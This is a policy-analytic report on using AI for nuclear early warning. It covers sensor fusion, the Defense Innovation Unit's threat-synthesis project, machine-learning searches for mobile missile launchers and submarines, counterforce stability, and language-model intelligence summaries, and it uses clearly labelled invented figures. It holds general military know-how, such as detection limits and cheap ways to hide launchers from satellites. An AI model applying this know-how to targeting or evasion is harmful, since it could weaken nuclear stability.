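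A model could also compare a launch with known missiles. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests using the infrared signature, the pattern of heat that a motor gives off, to help decide whether a warning is credible. Real training data exist, but Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, expect that developers will have to add simulated signatures for newer or rarely tested missiles. The comparison will therefore be least reliable for those missiles. A model limited to a fixed list of types will also assign a new missile to the closest known type. If the model can return "none of these", a crew should not treat that result as a sign that the launch is harmless.

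Agahi also proposes using AI to spot faulty sensors from unusual patterns in their readings, since technical failures caused several past false alarms. Such a system would be useful but hard to train. Hruby and Miller note that there are few data on failures of warning systems, so developers would have to simulate them carefully. Even a known fault can be hard to detect. In June 1980, engineers wrote code specifically to recognise a fault, but when the fault recurred three days after they first saw it, the code did not catch it straight away.

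A fault detector could also classify real missiles as a malfunction, because an attack might begin with jamming or a cyberattack that makes sensors behave strangely. As with the false-track filter, labelling suspect reports would be safer than hiding them.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's project

In September 2026, the Pentagon requested an AI tool that would do much of this work in one system. The Defense Innovation Unit, which issued the request as *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, says existing tools have trouble separating closely spaced objects, following new threats and keeping models of weapons up to date. It wants the software to take in live video, sensor data and intelligence reports, and to update its models of weapon performance in real time. The software would send its results both to people's screens and directly to other machines, to "drive automated command-and-control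 (C2) workflows".

Its requirements do not mention nuclear warning, and Military Times presents the project as missile defence. Agahi cites it as an example of AI that could help nuclear early warning. This inference is plausible, since missile defence and early warning use much of the same data, but it is Agahi's own. Bids closed on 24 September 2026, so the project is a plan for a prototype.

Some of the requirements would help with shared errors. Bidders must provide confidence scores, transparent reasoning and data provenance (a record of where each piece of information came from). They must also document their models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. Good provenance would let an officer see whether two reports were independent. But the record would have to include the software that processed each report as well as the sensor, because in the 1979 false alarm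 a list of four command centres would have looked like four confirmations.

Besides the five-second limit on delay, the request sets figures for data volume, with bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes a minute, but none for accuracy. Bidders can gain an advantage by showing that they can test their models on representative operational cases, but this is not a "must have". They will demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, and a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without further competition. Unless the unit adds accuracy targets later, a prototype could be judged successful for little more than its speed.

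If the model's score includes intelligence reports, people may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose reports of missiles leaving their garrisons should raise the odds of an attack 100-fold. If the score already reflects those reports and officers in the conference raise the odds again because of them, their odds will be 100 times too high. To avoid this, the tool would need to show a score based on the sensors alone as well as the combined score.

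### Many uncertified satellites and a few certified ones

The Pentagon is also adding many small satellites to the few large ones it has relied on. SBIRS has nuclear certification, which Hays describes as a rigorous process to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended, even under attack. Networks of smaller satellites in other orbits may contribute warning data, but they lack this certification. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports that the Defense Innovation Unit also plans to demonstrate low-cost sensors, based on commercial products, in orbit within two years.

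Hays asks, but does not answer, how much weight such data should have when a report from SBIRS alone might be enough to wake the president. In principle, many weak sensors can equal a strong one. Ten independent reports that each double the estimated odds of an attack together multiply those odds by 1,024, slightly more than one report with a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

Small satellites built to one design are unlikely to be independent because they share software and parts. The same bug or odd reflection could produce the same error in many of them, so ten reports might be worth little more than one. Because they all use infrared sensors, they also cannot meet the requirement for detection by two different physical principles, however many of them agree.

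Certification also does not determine how much weight each sensor's report should get. It gives assurance that a system will behave as expected, but a certified system may not be the most sensitive one available. A small satellite in a low orbit is closer to the missile and may detect a dim motor that SBIRS misses. To weigh the satellite's report properly, officers need to know how often it gives false alarms, including in unusual conditions. A model could learn the weights from the sensors' past performance, but almost all of that data would come from peacetime.

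Under a cautious rule, operators could use data from uncertified satellites to decide where to point certified sensors, but not as confirmation. Even this could make the sensors less independent. If a radar crew lowered its detection threshold in the area a satellite had flagged, random noise there would be more likely to be mistaken for a missile.

Officers could also use the small satellites mainly as a reason to doubt a warning. If SBIRS reported a launch and thirty small satellites with a clear view detected nothing, it would make sense to wait. But an enemy who blinded the small satellites could discredit a true warning. Ignoring them altogether also has a drawback, because the Pentagon wants them partly in case an enemy destroys the large ones, which General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets". Hays finds that the Pentagon is deploying the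 new networks faster than it is answering such questions.

### Whether fusion reduces false alarms

Saltini and colleagues assume that AI-driven fusion will reduce false positives and speed up the confirmation of threats. Hays expects similar benefits from future sensor networks. Neither reports false-alarm rates measured before and after fusion. The Space Force did cut false tracks by 80%, but it did so with a filter for infrared tracks, not by combining different kinds of sensor.

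In theory, the effect depends on how the system combines the reports. The next table again uses invented figures, for two independent sensors that each miss 1% of real attacks and give a false alarm on one in 1,000 quiet occasions.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per million quiet occasions | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1,000 | 1% |
| Both sensors must agree | 1 | 2% |
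| Either sensor is enough | about 2,000 | 0.01% |

Combining two sensors reduces false alarms a thousandfold if both must agree, but doubles them if either is enough to raise an alarm. A learned model could use a more flexible rule, but it would still have to trade false alarms against missed attacks.

It is also hard to get both fewer false alarms and faster confirmation from the same sensors. A radar can confirm a launch only after the missile has risen into range. Better software might save seconds of processing, but it cannot make the missile detectable by radar any sooner. A system that gave high confidence before the radar could detect anything would be faster because it had skipped that check. Hays warns that automated acceleration risks bypassing the sensors needed to corroborate a first indication.

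The claim is therefore reasonable for errors that begin in a single sensor, as long as the system waits for a second sensor and processes their data separately. It does not hold for errors in the fusion system itself, which caused the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

### What a launch means

Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a threat. Old records support this distinction. In *False Missile Alerts* (June 1980), Brown told Carter about some 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. Duty officers conferred and quickly dismissed most of them, often because the tracks pointed in a harmless direction. A few lasted long enough, or looked strange enough, for Strategic Air Command to take precautions such as alerting crews.

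One of the stranger cases had occurred that March. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the sensors detected launches from a site in the Kuril Islands, which was not unusual. But the "fan" of one missile, the area where it might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference. The missile was real and the sensors had worked, so no filter for false alarms could have settled whether it was a threat.

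Better tracking could still have helped, because a more precise path narrows the fan of possible impact points. The objection is strongest for questions that no sensor could answer. Radar and infrared cannot show whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, or whether it was launched by accident. The objection is much weaker for a large attack, since hundreds of missiles heading for American bases would leave little doubt about the attacker's intent.

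The Defense Innovation Unit wants its tool to go beyond detection by assigning events to specific actors and uncovering "predictive threat behaviors far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". If people could not have found such a pattern themselves, they would struggle to check it in the minutes available. A single confidence score would make checking even harder. For the missile from the Kurils, a score of 0.9 could mean high confidence that the object was a missile, that it would land in North America, or that the Soviet Union was attacking. Crews would need a separate score for each of these judgments.

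## Finding mobile launchers and submarines

Indications and warning depends partly on finding the vehicles and submarines that carry an adversary's nuclear missiles. Machine learning could help analysts search far more images and recordings than they have time to review themselves. States put missiles on vehicles and submarines so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a first strike. Software that finds these launchers can improve warning, but it can also threaten the forces a state relies on to retaliate.

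A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries a missile, raises it upright and fires it. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) lists 124 such launchers for China's intercontinental missiles and about 250 for the shorter-range DF-26. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video with machine learning, but the Pentagon has not published error rates for finding another country's nuclear launchers. The public evidence comes from academic tests on other objects.

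### Searching a satellite picture

A satellite picture is too large for a classifier to process at once, so software cuts it into small overlapping squares, called chips, and scores each one. It then merges neighbouring chips that score above a threshold into a single candidate, which an analyst checks.

Even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it searches a large area. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy would make about 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres of half-metre imagery, because it has to score millions of image chips.

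Researchers tested a neural network detector on about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China that contained 16 known air defence missile sites. The detector had been trained on 101 sites elsewhere in the country and was more than 99% accurate in tests on those sites. It scored 19.7 million small image tiles from the search area, and 2,079 passed the threshold. Merging these detections left 354 candidates, which included all 16 known sites and 338 false positives, so fewer than 5% of the candidates were real.

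A second stage searched each candidate for things a missile site should contain, such as launch pads, missiles and launcher trucks. One way of combining these detections cut the false candidates from 338 to 39 and kept all 16 sites. Another cut them to 11 but missed one of the sites.

A list of candidates can save a lot of work even when most of them are wrong. In an earlier study of the same area, checking some 2,100 candidates took about 42 minutes on average, 81 times faster than searching the whole area by eye. That is fast enough for an analyst mapping air defences, who can spend an afternoon on the task, but less useful for finding a mobile launcher, which may move before the check is finished.

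Newer networks would probably improve on these 2020 results on the same pictures. But air defence sites are fixed, and much of the second stage's success came from their recognisable layout of pads. A launcher parked under trees has no such layout around it to help a network find it.

Recent public benchmarks do not test whether detectors can find mobile missile launchers. *SkySeaLand* (2026) contains 1,307 satellite pictures with 19,101 labelled objects, all in four classes of land and sea transport. Its smallest detector processes about 73 images a second and scores 60.5 out of 100 on a standard measure that accounts for both missed objects and false detections. The paper recommends further tests with training and test pictures from separate regions, so the score may not hold in a new country. *Learn Temporal Consistency For Robust Satellite Video Detector* (2026) uses satellite video with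 12 categories of aircraft, ships and trains.

Scores also depend heavily on the task and the measure. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) reports accuracies above 95% for aircraft, cars and ships. But it cites earlier work on a global set of satellite images in which no algorithm exceeded 30% mean average precision, a stricter measure that counts false detections across a whole image.

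### Radar pictures and misleading backgrounds

Ordinary cameras cannot see through cloud and are of little use at night, but synthetic aperture radar can work in both conditions. It sends out microwaves as it moves and builds a picture from the echoes. The picture looks unlike a photograph, and the same vehicle can look very different from another angle. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), camouflage and changes in a vehicle's configuration also alter its echoes, and movement blurs its image.

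For decades, the standard test for identifying vehicles in radar images has been MSTAR, a set of images from the 1990s showing ten types of military vehicle. Neural networks now score about 99% on it. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images to test what networks learn from them. Given only the background, a network identified the correct vehicle 73% of the time on the MSTAR dataset, compared with 10% for guessing, and 63% of the time on ATRNet-STAR, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The backgrounds differed enough between vehicle types to help identify the vehicle.

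This background clue fails in new places. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes, and it identified 96.8% of vehicles in other pictures of those scenes but only 22.8% in three new scenes. Removing the background raised the figure for the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. A larger model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in the new scenes, and on both datasets it relied on the background more than the first network did.

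Many of the available pictures of foreign mobile launchers probably show them in or near their garrisons, so a neural network trained on those pictures to detect launchers may partly learn to recognise garrisons. It would then pass its peacetime tests but fail when the launchers moved into forests during a crisis, when analysts would most need it.

Viewing angle had a large effect too. Shaya's networks averaged 57% accuracy when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Accuracy fell to 9% for some vehicle types when the training data included other types at the test angle but not them, mostly because the network classified them as types it knew from that angle. A network could similarly mistake a new kind of launcher for a familiar type if analysts have only a few pictures of it.

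In these tests, a network used aircraft radar to tell apart vehicles that someone had already found. A launcher for an intercontinental missile is much longer than a car, so telling it apart from cars should be easier than telling forty civilian models apart. But satellites usually provide less detail than aircraft. Liu and colleagues note that most public satellite radar datasets have a resolution coarser than one metre, which makes vehicles hard to detect in complex scenes.

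### Following a launcher between passes

A single picture shows where a launcher was when the satellite passed over. To follow the launcher, software links detections in successive pictures, much as it does for missile tracks. But here it can also compare the detections' size and shape, and rule out places a heavy truck could not reach.

The time between pictures matters most. Ten minutes after a picture is taken, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 7 kilometres of where it was seen. After two hours it could be anywhere within 80 kilometres, an area 144 times as large that may contain many other trucks.

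Software can also help choose where to look next. A radar satellite that covers a wide area in little detail might find a possible launcher and pass its position to a satellite or drone with a sharper but narrower view. Specialists call this tipping and cueing. The program has to rank the candidates by how likely they are to be real, how soon a sensor can reach them and how long they will probably stay put. A poor ranking wastes the sharper sensor's time on false detections, such as farm machinery. In the Chinese air defence search, Cannaday and colleagues used the second-stage clues to raise the real sites' average position on the list from about 63rd to about 16th.

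Continuous tracking would need many satellites. *Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021) simulated radar constellations and attacks on mobile missiles. It found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost on the order of a few hundred billion dollars. Launch and satellite prices may have changed since then. Better image recognition alone would not remove the need for frequent satellite passes.

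### An illustrative search

In a hypothetical example, a state searches a million square kilometres, roughly the area of Egypt, for 100 launchers. Its software finds 90% of them and makes one false detection per 1,000 square kilometres, about a quarter of the rate in the first stage in China (338 in 90,000 square kilometres).

Each pass then flags 90 launchers and 1,000 false candidates, so about 8% of the candidates are real. It misses another ten launchers.

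Suppose a second sensor checks every candidate before it can move, confirming 90% of the real ones and rejecting 95% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real candidates and 50 false ones, so 62% of the remaining candidates are real, but the search misses 19 launchers instead of ten.

The improvement is smaller if both sensors make the same mistakes. Suppose 200 of the false candidates are long trucks that the second sensor also misidentifies as launchers. It rejects 95% of the other 800, so 240 false candidates remain in total and only a quarter of the remaining candidates are real launchers.

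Frequent passes can also help the software remove false candidates, if these are random errors that appear in different places each time. The table is based on the assumption that the software keeps a candidate only if there is another detection within the distance a launcher could have driven between passes at 40 kilometres an hour.

| Time between passes | Area a launcher could reach | False candidates kept | Share of kept candidates that are real |
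|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 km² | about 34 | 70% |
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | about 130 | 39% |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | about 720 | 11% |
| 2 hours | 20,100 km² | nearly 1,000 | 8% |

A second pass five minutes after the first eliminates nearly all the false candidates. If the gap is two hours, the second pass eliminates very few, because almost every false candidate has another false detection within the distance a launcher could have driven in that time.

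Real errors are less random than this. A shed that looks like a launcher will probably look like one on every pass. Software can filter out objects that have stood in the same place for months, but a launcher that parked last night will also look stationary.

### Submarines

Sound travels far through seawater, but light and radar do not, so navies listen for submarines with microphones placed on the seabed, towed behind ships or carried by buoys dropped from aircraft. Software splits the sound into its frequencies and shows how they change over time. Pumps, gears and propellers produce steady tones, which appear as lines. A classifier can compare these patterns with recordings of known vessels to help distinguish submarines from merchant ships, whales and waves.

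One group of microphones usually gives only a direction, so the software combines directions from several groups to estimate a position, then links the estimates over hours into a track. A patrol aircraft or another submarine can then search that area more closely. Satellite pictures also help by showing which submarines have left port, and some sensors are designed to detect disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field or on the sea surface.

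Navies keep their recordings of foreign submarines secret, and there are no public error rates comparable to those for vehicles. The gaps between detections can also be much longer. A day after its last detection, a submarine moving at only 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 180,000 square kilometres.

Whether a submarine is found may depend more on how noisy it is than on how good the classifier is. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China's Type 094 missile submarines as far noisier than American and Russian ones, and reports that China keeps one of its six on patrol at a time. Better software would probably threaten these submarines before quieter ones. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, speculates that future AI could make the oceans "transparent".

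### Why better tracking could encourage early use

Nuclear deterrence rests largely on retaliation. A state that can strike back after an attack gives its enemy a strong reason not to attack, and can itself wait before responding to a doubtful warning. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is weakening the ability to retaliate. States have protected their weapons by putting them in hardened shelters or by hiding them, but the paper argues that more accurate weapons have made shelters less effective and remote sensing has made hiding less effective.

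A government that fears losing its launchers can respond in several ways, all risky. It can send them out of their garrisons early in a crisis, which an adversary may take as preparation for an attack. It can plan to launch on warning, before enemy missiles arrive, which leaves less time to discover that a warning is false. Or it can use some weapons first because it expects to lose them otherwise. People would still make these decisions, but software that finds launchers could change which choice seems safest to them.

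John Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has said that widespread use of AI to continuously monitor other states' nuclear forces would be especially destabilising, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*.

Detection software may be dangerous even if it works poorly. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists the difficulty of judging how AI affects the military balance as a risk in itself. A government cannot test its rival's detector. If it assumes a 95% detection rate when the true figure is 30%, it may adopt a dangerous posture to counter an ability its rival does not have.

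China has taken steps that fit the argument. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026) reported for Reuters that satellite images showed more than 80 pads, possibly for mobile launchers and air defence batteries, near the Hami missile silos. Some scholars told Reuters the complex seemed intended to ensure China could retaliate after an American first strike. China is also building the radars and satellites it would need to respond on warning. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that the Chinese military's emphasis on fast reactions and on merging sensor data weakens dual phenomenology and makes false alarms more likely to lead to escalation.

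Neither source shows that AI caused these changes. China would have reason to worry about accurate missiles and American missile defences even if analysts still searched images without AI.

### Some launchers or all of them

Critics reply that the launchers' owners can adapt too. In a letter published by the American Physical Society, they objected that Lieber and Press had not compared progress in hiding weapons with progress in finding them. Jamming and attacks on satellites may improve as fast as the sensors do.

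Many ways to hide a mobile launcher are cheap. Crews can park in tunnels, forests or ordinary warehouses, cover the launcher with netting, or move between predictable satellite passes. They can also set out decoys. In the illustrative search, if the software flagged decoys as often as real launchers, 500 decoys would add 450 false candidates, and a second sensor of the same kind might not remove them. Crews might also alter a vehicle's appearance specifically to deceive a model. MacDonald concluded that low-cost or existing countermeasures would make space radar unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

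An attacker also needs to find nearly every launcher, whereas a detection rate of 90% would be excellent for most other purposes. If the search finds each of 100 launchers independently with a probability of 90%, it misses ten on average, and the chance of finding all 100 is about one in 38,000. At 99% per launcher, that chance is only 37%. The chance of finding all 100 reaches 90% only when the probability for each launcher is 99.9%.

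The independence assumption matters here because cloud, a network failure or an unfamiliar forest could hide dozens of launchers at once, while one intelligence source inside a missile brigade could reveal them all.

Recent wars provide some evidence for both sides. During Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran, Operation Rising Lion, Iran's first two waves of retaliation included 150 ballistic missiles, but later waves included only tens. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. CSIS regards this campaign as a better guide to a nuclear case than the failed American hunt for Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because Israel had more at stake and had spent years preparing. But that preparation included agents and smuggled drones, so the results cannot be credited to image recognition alone. By Israel's own figures, two thirds of the launchers survived, and a nuclear-armed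 state with that many left could still retaliate.

CSIS also modelled an American nuclear strike on China's mobile missiles, using detection probabilities from a 2020 study by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang. Few launchers survived a surprise attack in peacetime. Up to 22 might survive if they were on high alert in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS considers this a weak force compared with China's total arsenal, but still describes an attack as very difficult and dangerous.

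The blogger pimpale (2026), in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons whose locations an attacker already knows, so the peacetime result has little to do with AI. Satellite tracking matters once the launchers have dispersed. Pimpale expects that satellites and AI could find most dispersed launchers by the mid-2030s, but also expects tunnels and decoys to appear fairly quickly.

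The survivability argument is therefore strongest for a state with few launchers, little room to hide them and no quiet submarines. Published detection results fall far short of the 99.9% an attacker would want against a large, dispersed force. The argument that leaders may fear such an attack anyway is harder to rebut, because it does not depend on the detection rate.

### Left of launch

Planners often draw a missile attack as a timeline that runs from left to right, so actions against a missile before it flies are called "left of launch" operations. They include cyberattacks, sabotage and jamming as well as air strikes on launchers.

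The first public use of the term "left of launch" appears to be in a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy, according to The New Republic. The memo called for a cheaper and more sustainable approach to missile defence that would include "'left-of-launch' and other non-kinetic means", meaning methods that don't use physical force. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that a 2019 Pentagon review made attack operations part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and protective measures such as dispersal. She called this a "kinetic version of left of launch".

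These documents support the claim that the United States has considered striking missiles before launch, but the passages that The New Republic quotes do not mention AI. The article infers AI's role mainly from contracts and company statements. Its main example is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions and reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The article suggests that the software could therefore serve left-of-launch operations, which is possible, but it cites no document that assigns the software such a task. It also draws on AI-supported intelligence in the 2026 war against Iran, but Iran was not nuclear-armed.

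Rhombus's software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78%, were accurate. The New Republic observes that this might not be good enough for starting a nuclear conflict. Readers can tell very little about the software's reliability from this figure without a list of what the company predicted, since anyone who always forecasts a day without a missile launch will usually be right.

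A pre-emptive strike on launchers would depend on the same search. If 8% of candidates were real launchers, as in the illustrative example, a commander who attacked every candidate would hit 11 wrong places for each real launcher. Even a perfect list of launcher locations would not show whether the other side intended to fire.

Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that if intelligence on a launcher in a forest is slightly out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. A conventional weapon already circling nearby could destroy it faster. The United States might then need fewer nuclear weapons, which Vaddi suggests could help arms control. But the other state would lose its launcher either way, and a president might find a conventional strike easier to approve.

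### Verification and reassurance

The same software can also make war less likely. In another analysis, CSIS notes that monitoring can confirm that an adversary is not preparing an attack and make promises about weapons easier to check, but warns that it can also reduce confidence in the ability to retaliate. McDonnell and colleagues write that AI could help nuclear forces survive, give leaders more time and help calm a crisis. A state could, for example, run a detector on pictures of its own launchers to find those that are badly hidden.

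Verifying a treaty limit is much easier than tracking launchers. Suppose the 100 launchers in the example are all at 20 known garrisons of 10 square kilometres each. The software then searches only 200 square kilometres, so it finds 90 launchers with an average of 0.2 false detections. Verification can also often rely on day-old images, which are useless for aiming at a moving launcher.

Such counts could provide early reassurance in a crisis. If a report claims that an adversary has sent out its launchers, but most are visibly still in their garrisons, analysts have good reason to doubt the report. Missing launchers are harder to interpret, since they may be in sheds, on exercise, or on the roads because their owner fears an attack.

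Rhombus officials told Politico that their software had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation, though it could have looked like it. The New Republic's account includes no public confirmation from either government. If the claim is true, the kind of monitoring that worries critics can also help calm a crisis.

States could help with verification, without revealing where dispersed launchers are, by agreeing to share delayed pictures of garrisons or to open shelter roofs at set times so that the other side can count what is inside by satellite. Such agreements would not limit what either side does with its own satellites, and neither side could easily check how often the other was looking.

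## Summarising intelligence and forecasting an attack

For indications and warning, intelligence analysts have to weigh counts of launchers in their garrisons together with intercepted messages, agents' accounts and newspaper articles. Language models can translate and summarise such material much faster than people can read it, but it is less clear whether their summaries keep the caveats and sources that an analyst needs to judge a warning.

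### Watching for preparations

Analysts start with a list of indicators, which are steps that an adversary would probably take before an attack. A good indicator is common before an attack, rare at other times and hard to hide. Analysts record which indicators appear, compare them with what is normal for the time of year, and revise their estimate of the chance of an attack as reports arrive.

An adversary's actions usually fit several explanations. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed how American analysts had judged Soviet fears of a US attack in the early 1980s. It criticised them for settling on one explanation and explaining away the facts that did not fit. On questions this grave, the board wanted analysts to set out each serious explanation with a rough probability that it was right and an assessment of the danger to the United States of wrongly rejecting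 it. It also endorsed listing future developments that would change the estimate.

An invented case shows how an estimate can change over several weeks. A rival cancels leave at its missile bases, then moves warheads out of storage, while its leaders keep their public engagements. The rival could be holding an exercise, going on defensive alert because it fears attack, or preparing to attack. To apply Bayes' rule, analysts multiply each explanation's probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, shown in the second column, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

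| Report | Chance of the report in an exercise / defensive alert / attack | Exercise | Defensive alert | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Leave cancelled | 50% / 90% / 90% | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| Warheads leave storage | 2% / 50% / 90% | 16% | 70% | 14% |
| Leaders keep engagements | 95% / 80% / 30% | 20% | 75% | 6% |

By the end, a defensive alert is by far the most likely explanation. The 6% chance of an attack may still deserve the most attention because ignoring a real attack would be so damaging. But putting forces on alert is also risky, since a government that already fears an attack could take the alert as confirmation.

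The second column is the method's weak point. Analysts can find out how often a rival cancels leave in ordinary months, but they have no past nuclear attacks from which to estimate how often it would do so before one.

### What a language model could do with the reports

Translation can change how certain a report sounds, for example by turning "may move" into "will move". It can also garble names. The KGB's catalogue *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) survives in a German translation that calls Fort Ritchie, an American command shelter, "Fort Ritzi". A search for "Fort Ritchie" would miss that entry.

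Many retrieval systems avoid this problem by searching for meaning instead of exact words. They convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then fetch the passages whose numbers most closely match the question's. The language model writes its answer from those passages, so it cannot use a report that is in an unconnected database or that ranked just below the cut-off. The wording of the question also affects which reports the system fetches. Asking "What signs are there of an attack?" will tend to fetch alarming reports and leave out reports of normal activity, such as officers going on holiday.

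Summaries save space by cutting qualifications, which can be the most important part of a warning report. PFIAB learned that during NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983, some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic-looking dummy warheads. Suppose the warhead report in the invented case had included the words "possibly training rounds". An exercise might then produce such a report 30% of the time instead of 2%, and the estimated probability of an attack at that point would be about 4%. If a summary dropped those three words, the estimate would be 14%.

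A model that links reports can make two opposite mistakes. It may treat an agent's report and a newspaper story that came from the same agent as separate sources. Counting the warhead evidence twice would raise the estimated probability of an attack from 14% to 26%. It may also treat two officers with the same surname as one person, and so wrongly connect a missile brigade to a warhead depot.

Software flags change by comparing new reports with a baseline. A rise in launcher sightings could mean that more launchers are on the road, or only that more satellites are overhead. If activity grows slowly, the baseline may rise with it and the software may flag nothing.

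People make all these mistakes too, and PFIAB's review gives some reasons to want a language model's help. Double agents had revealed that Warsaw Pact intelligence services were changing what they looked for, but no one linked this to the American warning system's list of key indicators. Many officials also told the board they could not match secret American military activity with Soviet activity that might be a response to it. A model could have suggested such links for analysts to check, if it had had access to both sets of records.

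### RYaN's computer model

The Soviet Union tried to automate part of this work in a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The programme included a computer model that compared the strength of the superpowers and a catalogue of signs for intelligence officers to watch for.

The main account of the model comes from PFIAB, which drew on intelligence reports and spells the name VRYAN. The KGB developed the model in the 1970s. Its database held about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept the database up to date.

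The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and calculated a figure for the Soviet Union. Its experts considered 60 safe and 70 a desirable margin. If the figure dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45.

The program measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, and the program calculated how close it was to that superiority. No result could have shown that the assumption was wrong. The choice of factors was also doubtful, because factors that decided a long conventional war may matter little in a nuclear one.

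It is unclear how much the model influenced Soviet leaders. PFIAB suspected that a scientific-looking number appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers. Its report includes a claim, partly blacked out, that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of its score falling below 40. But PFIAB found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top political body, had made contingency plans based on the model.

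### RYaN's list of indicators

The KGB catalogue of 1984 covers politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Some entries are sensible military signs, such as crews stopping routine maintenance at missile launch pads, or two or three missile submarines leaving their base at Holy Loch in Scotland. Others concern daily life in Washington, including a crowded White House car park, former presidents arriving in the city, or officials suddenly leaving dinners.

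A single late-night meeting about any crisis could trigger many of the Washington signs. An analyst who judged that each of six signs tripled the odds of an attack, and treated the signs as independent, would raise the odds 729-fold. If one meeting caused all six signs, the odds should rise only about threefold.

*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes how the KGB and East Germany's Stasi developed the system. The catalogue grew to 292 indicators, and the Stasi reported in 1986 that it covered 226 of them to varying degrees. Fischer finds no sign that either service ranked the indicators or gave them numerical weights, and the files do not show how many indicators would have amounted to a warning.

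The KGB knew that the list could mislead. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a talk in which a KGB general, Lev Shapkin, pointed out that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might not require many of the steps on the list. He wanted to keep only the steps an attacker could not skip.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more, in what he called a "vicious circle". According to Wolf's note, the KGB also planned to remove anything that could identify a source before reports reached its RYaN analysts. This would have protected agents but made it harder to tell whether two reports came from the same person.

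The circle may have been weaker than Gordievsky suggested. The surviving monthly reports, from 1986 to 1989, are fairly sober, and the one on NATO's 1987 exercise correctly describes the nuclear consultations as practice. Vadim Bakatin, the last KGB chairman, said RYaN had amounted to regular reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Many historians believe that RYaN helped cause a nuclear crisis during Able Archer in 1983, but Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, considers this probably wrong.

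An analyst who asks a language model each morning for every sign of an attack could create the same one-sided flow of reports. Analysts should also require the model to look for signs of normal life, and should record the days when it finds nothing unusual.

### What Strategic Command wants

Admiral Richard Correll, who leads US Strategic Command, told a defence intelligence conference in Florida that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst could. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he also wants AI to find patterns that leaders may have missed, and he wants wargaming tools that can quickly model missions. He said AI would not replace people in key decisions.

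These are mostly goals. Correll said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology, partly because agencies and commands do not share their intelligence. The article names no AI system that his command uses for warning and gives no error rates, so it does not show whether earlier flags would give leaders more useful warnings or only more alarms to check.

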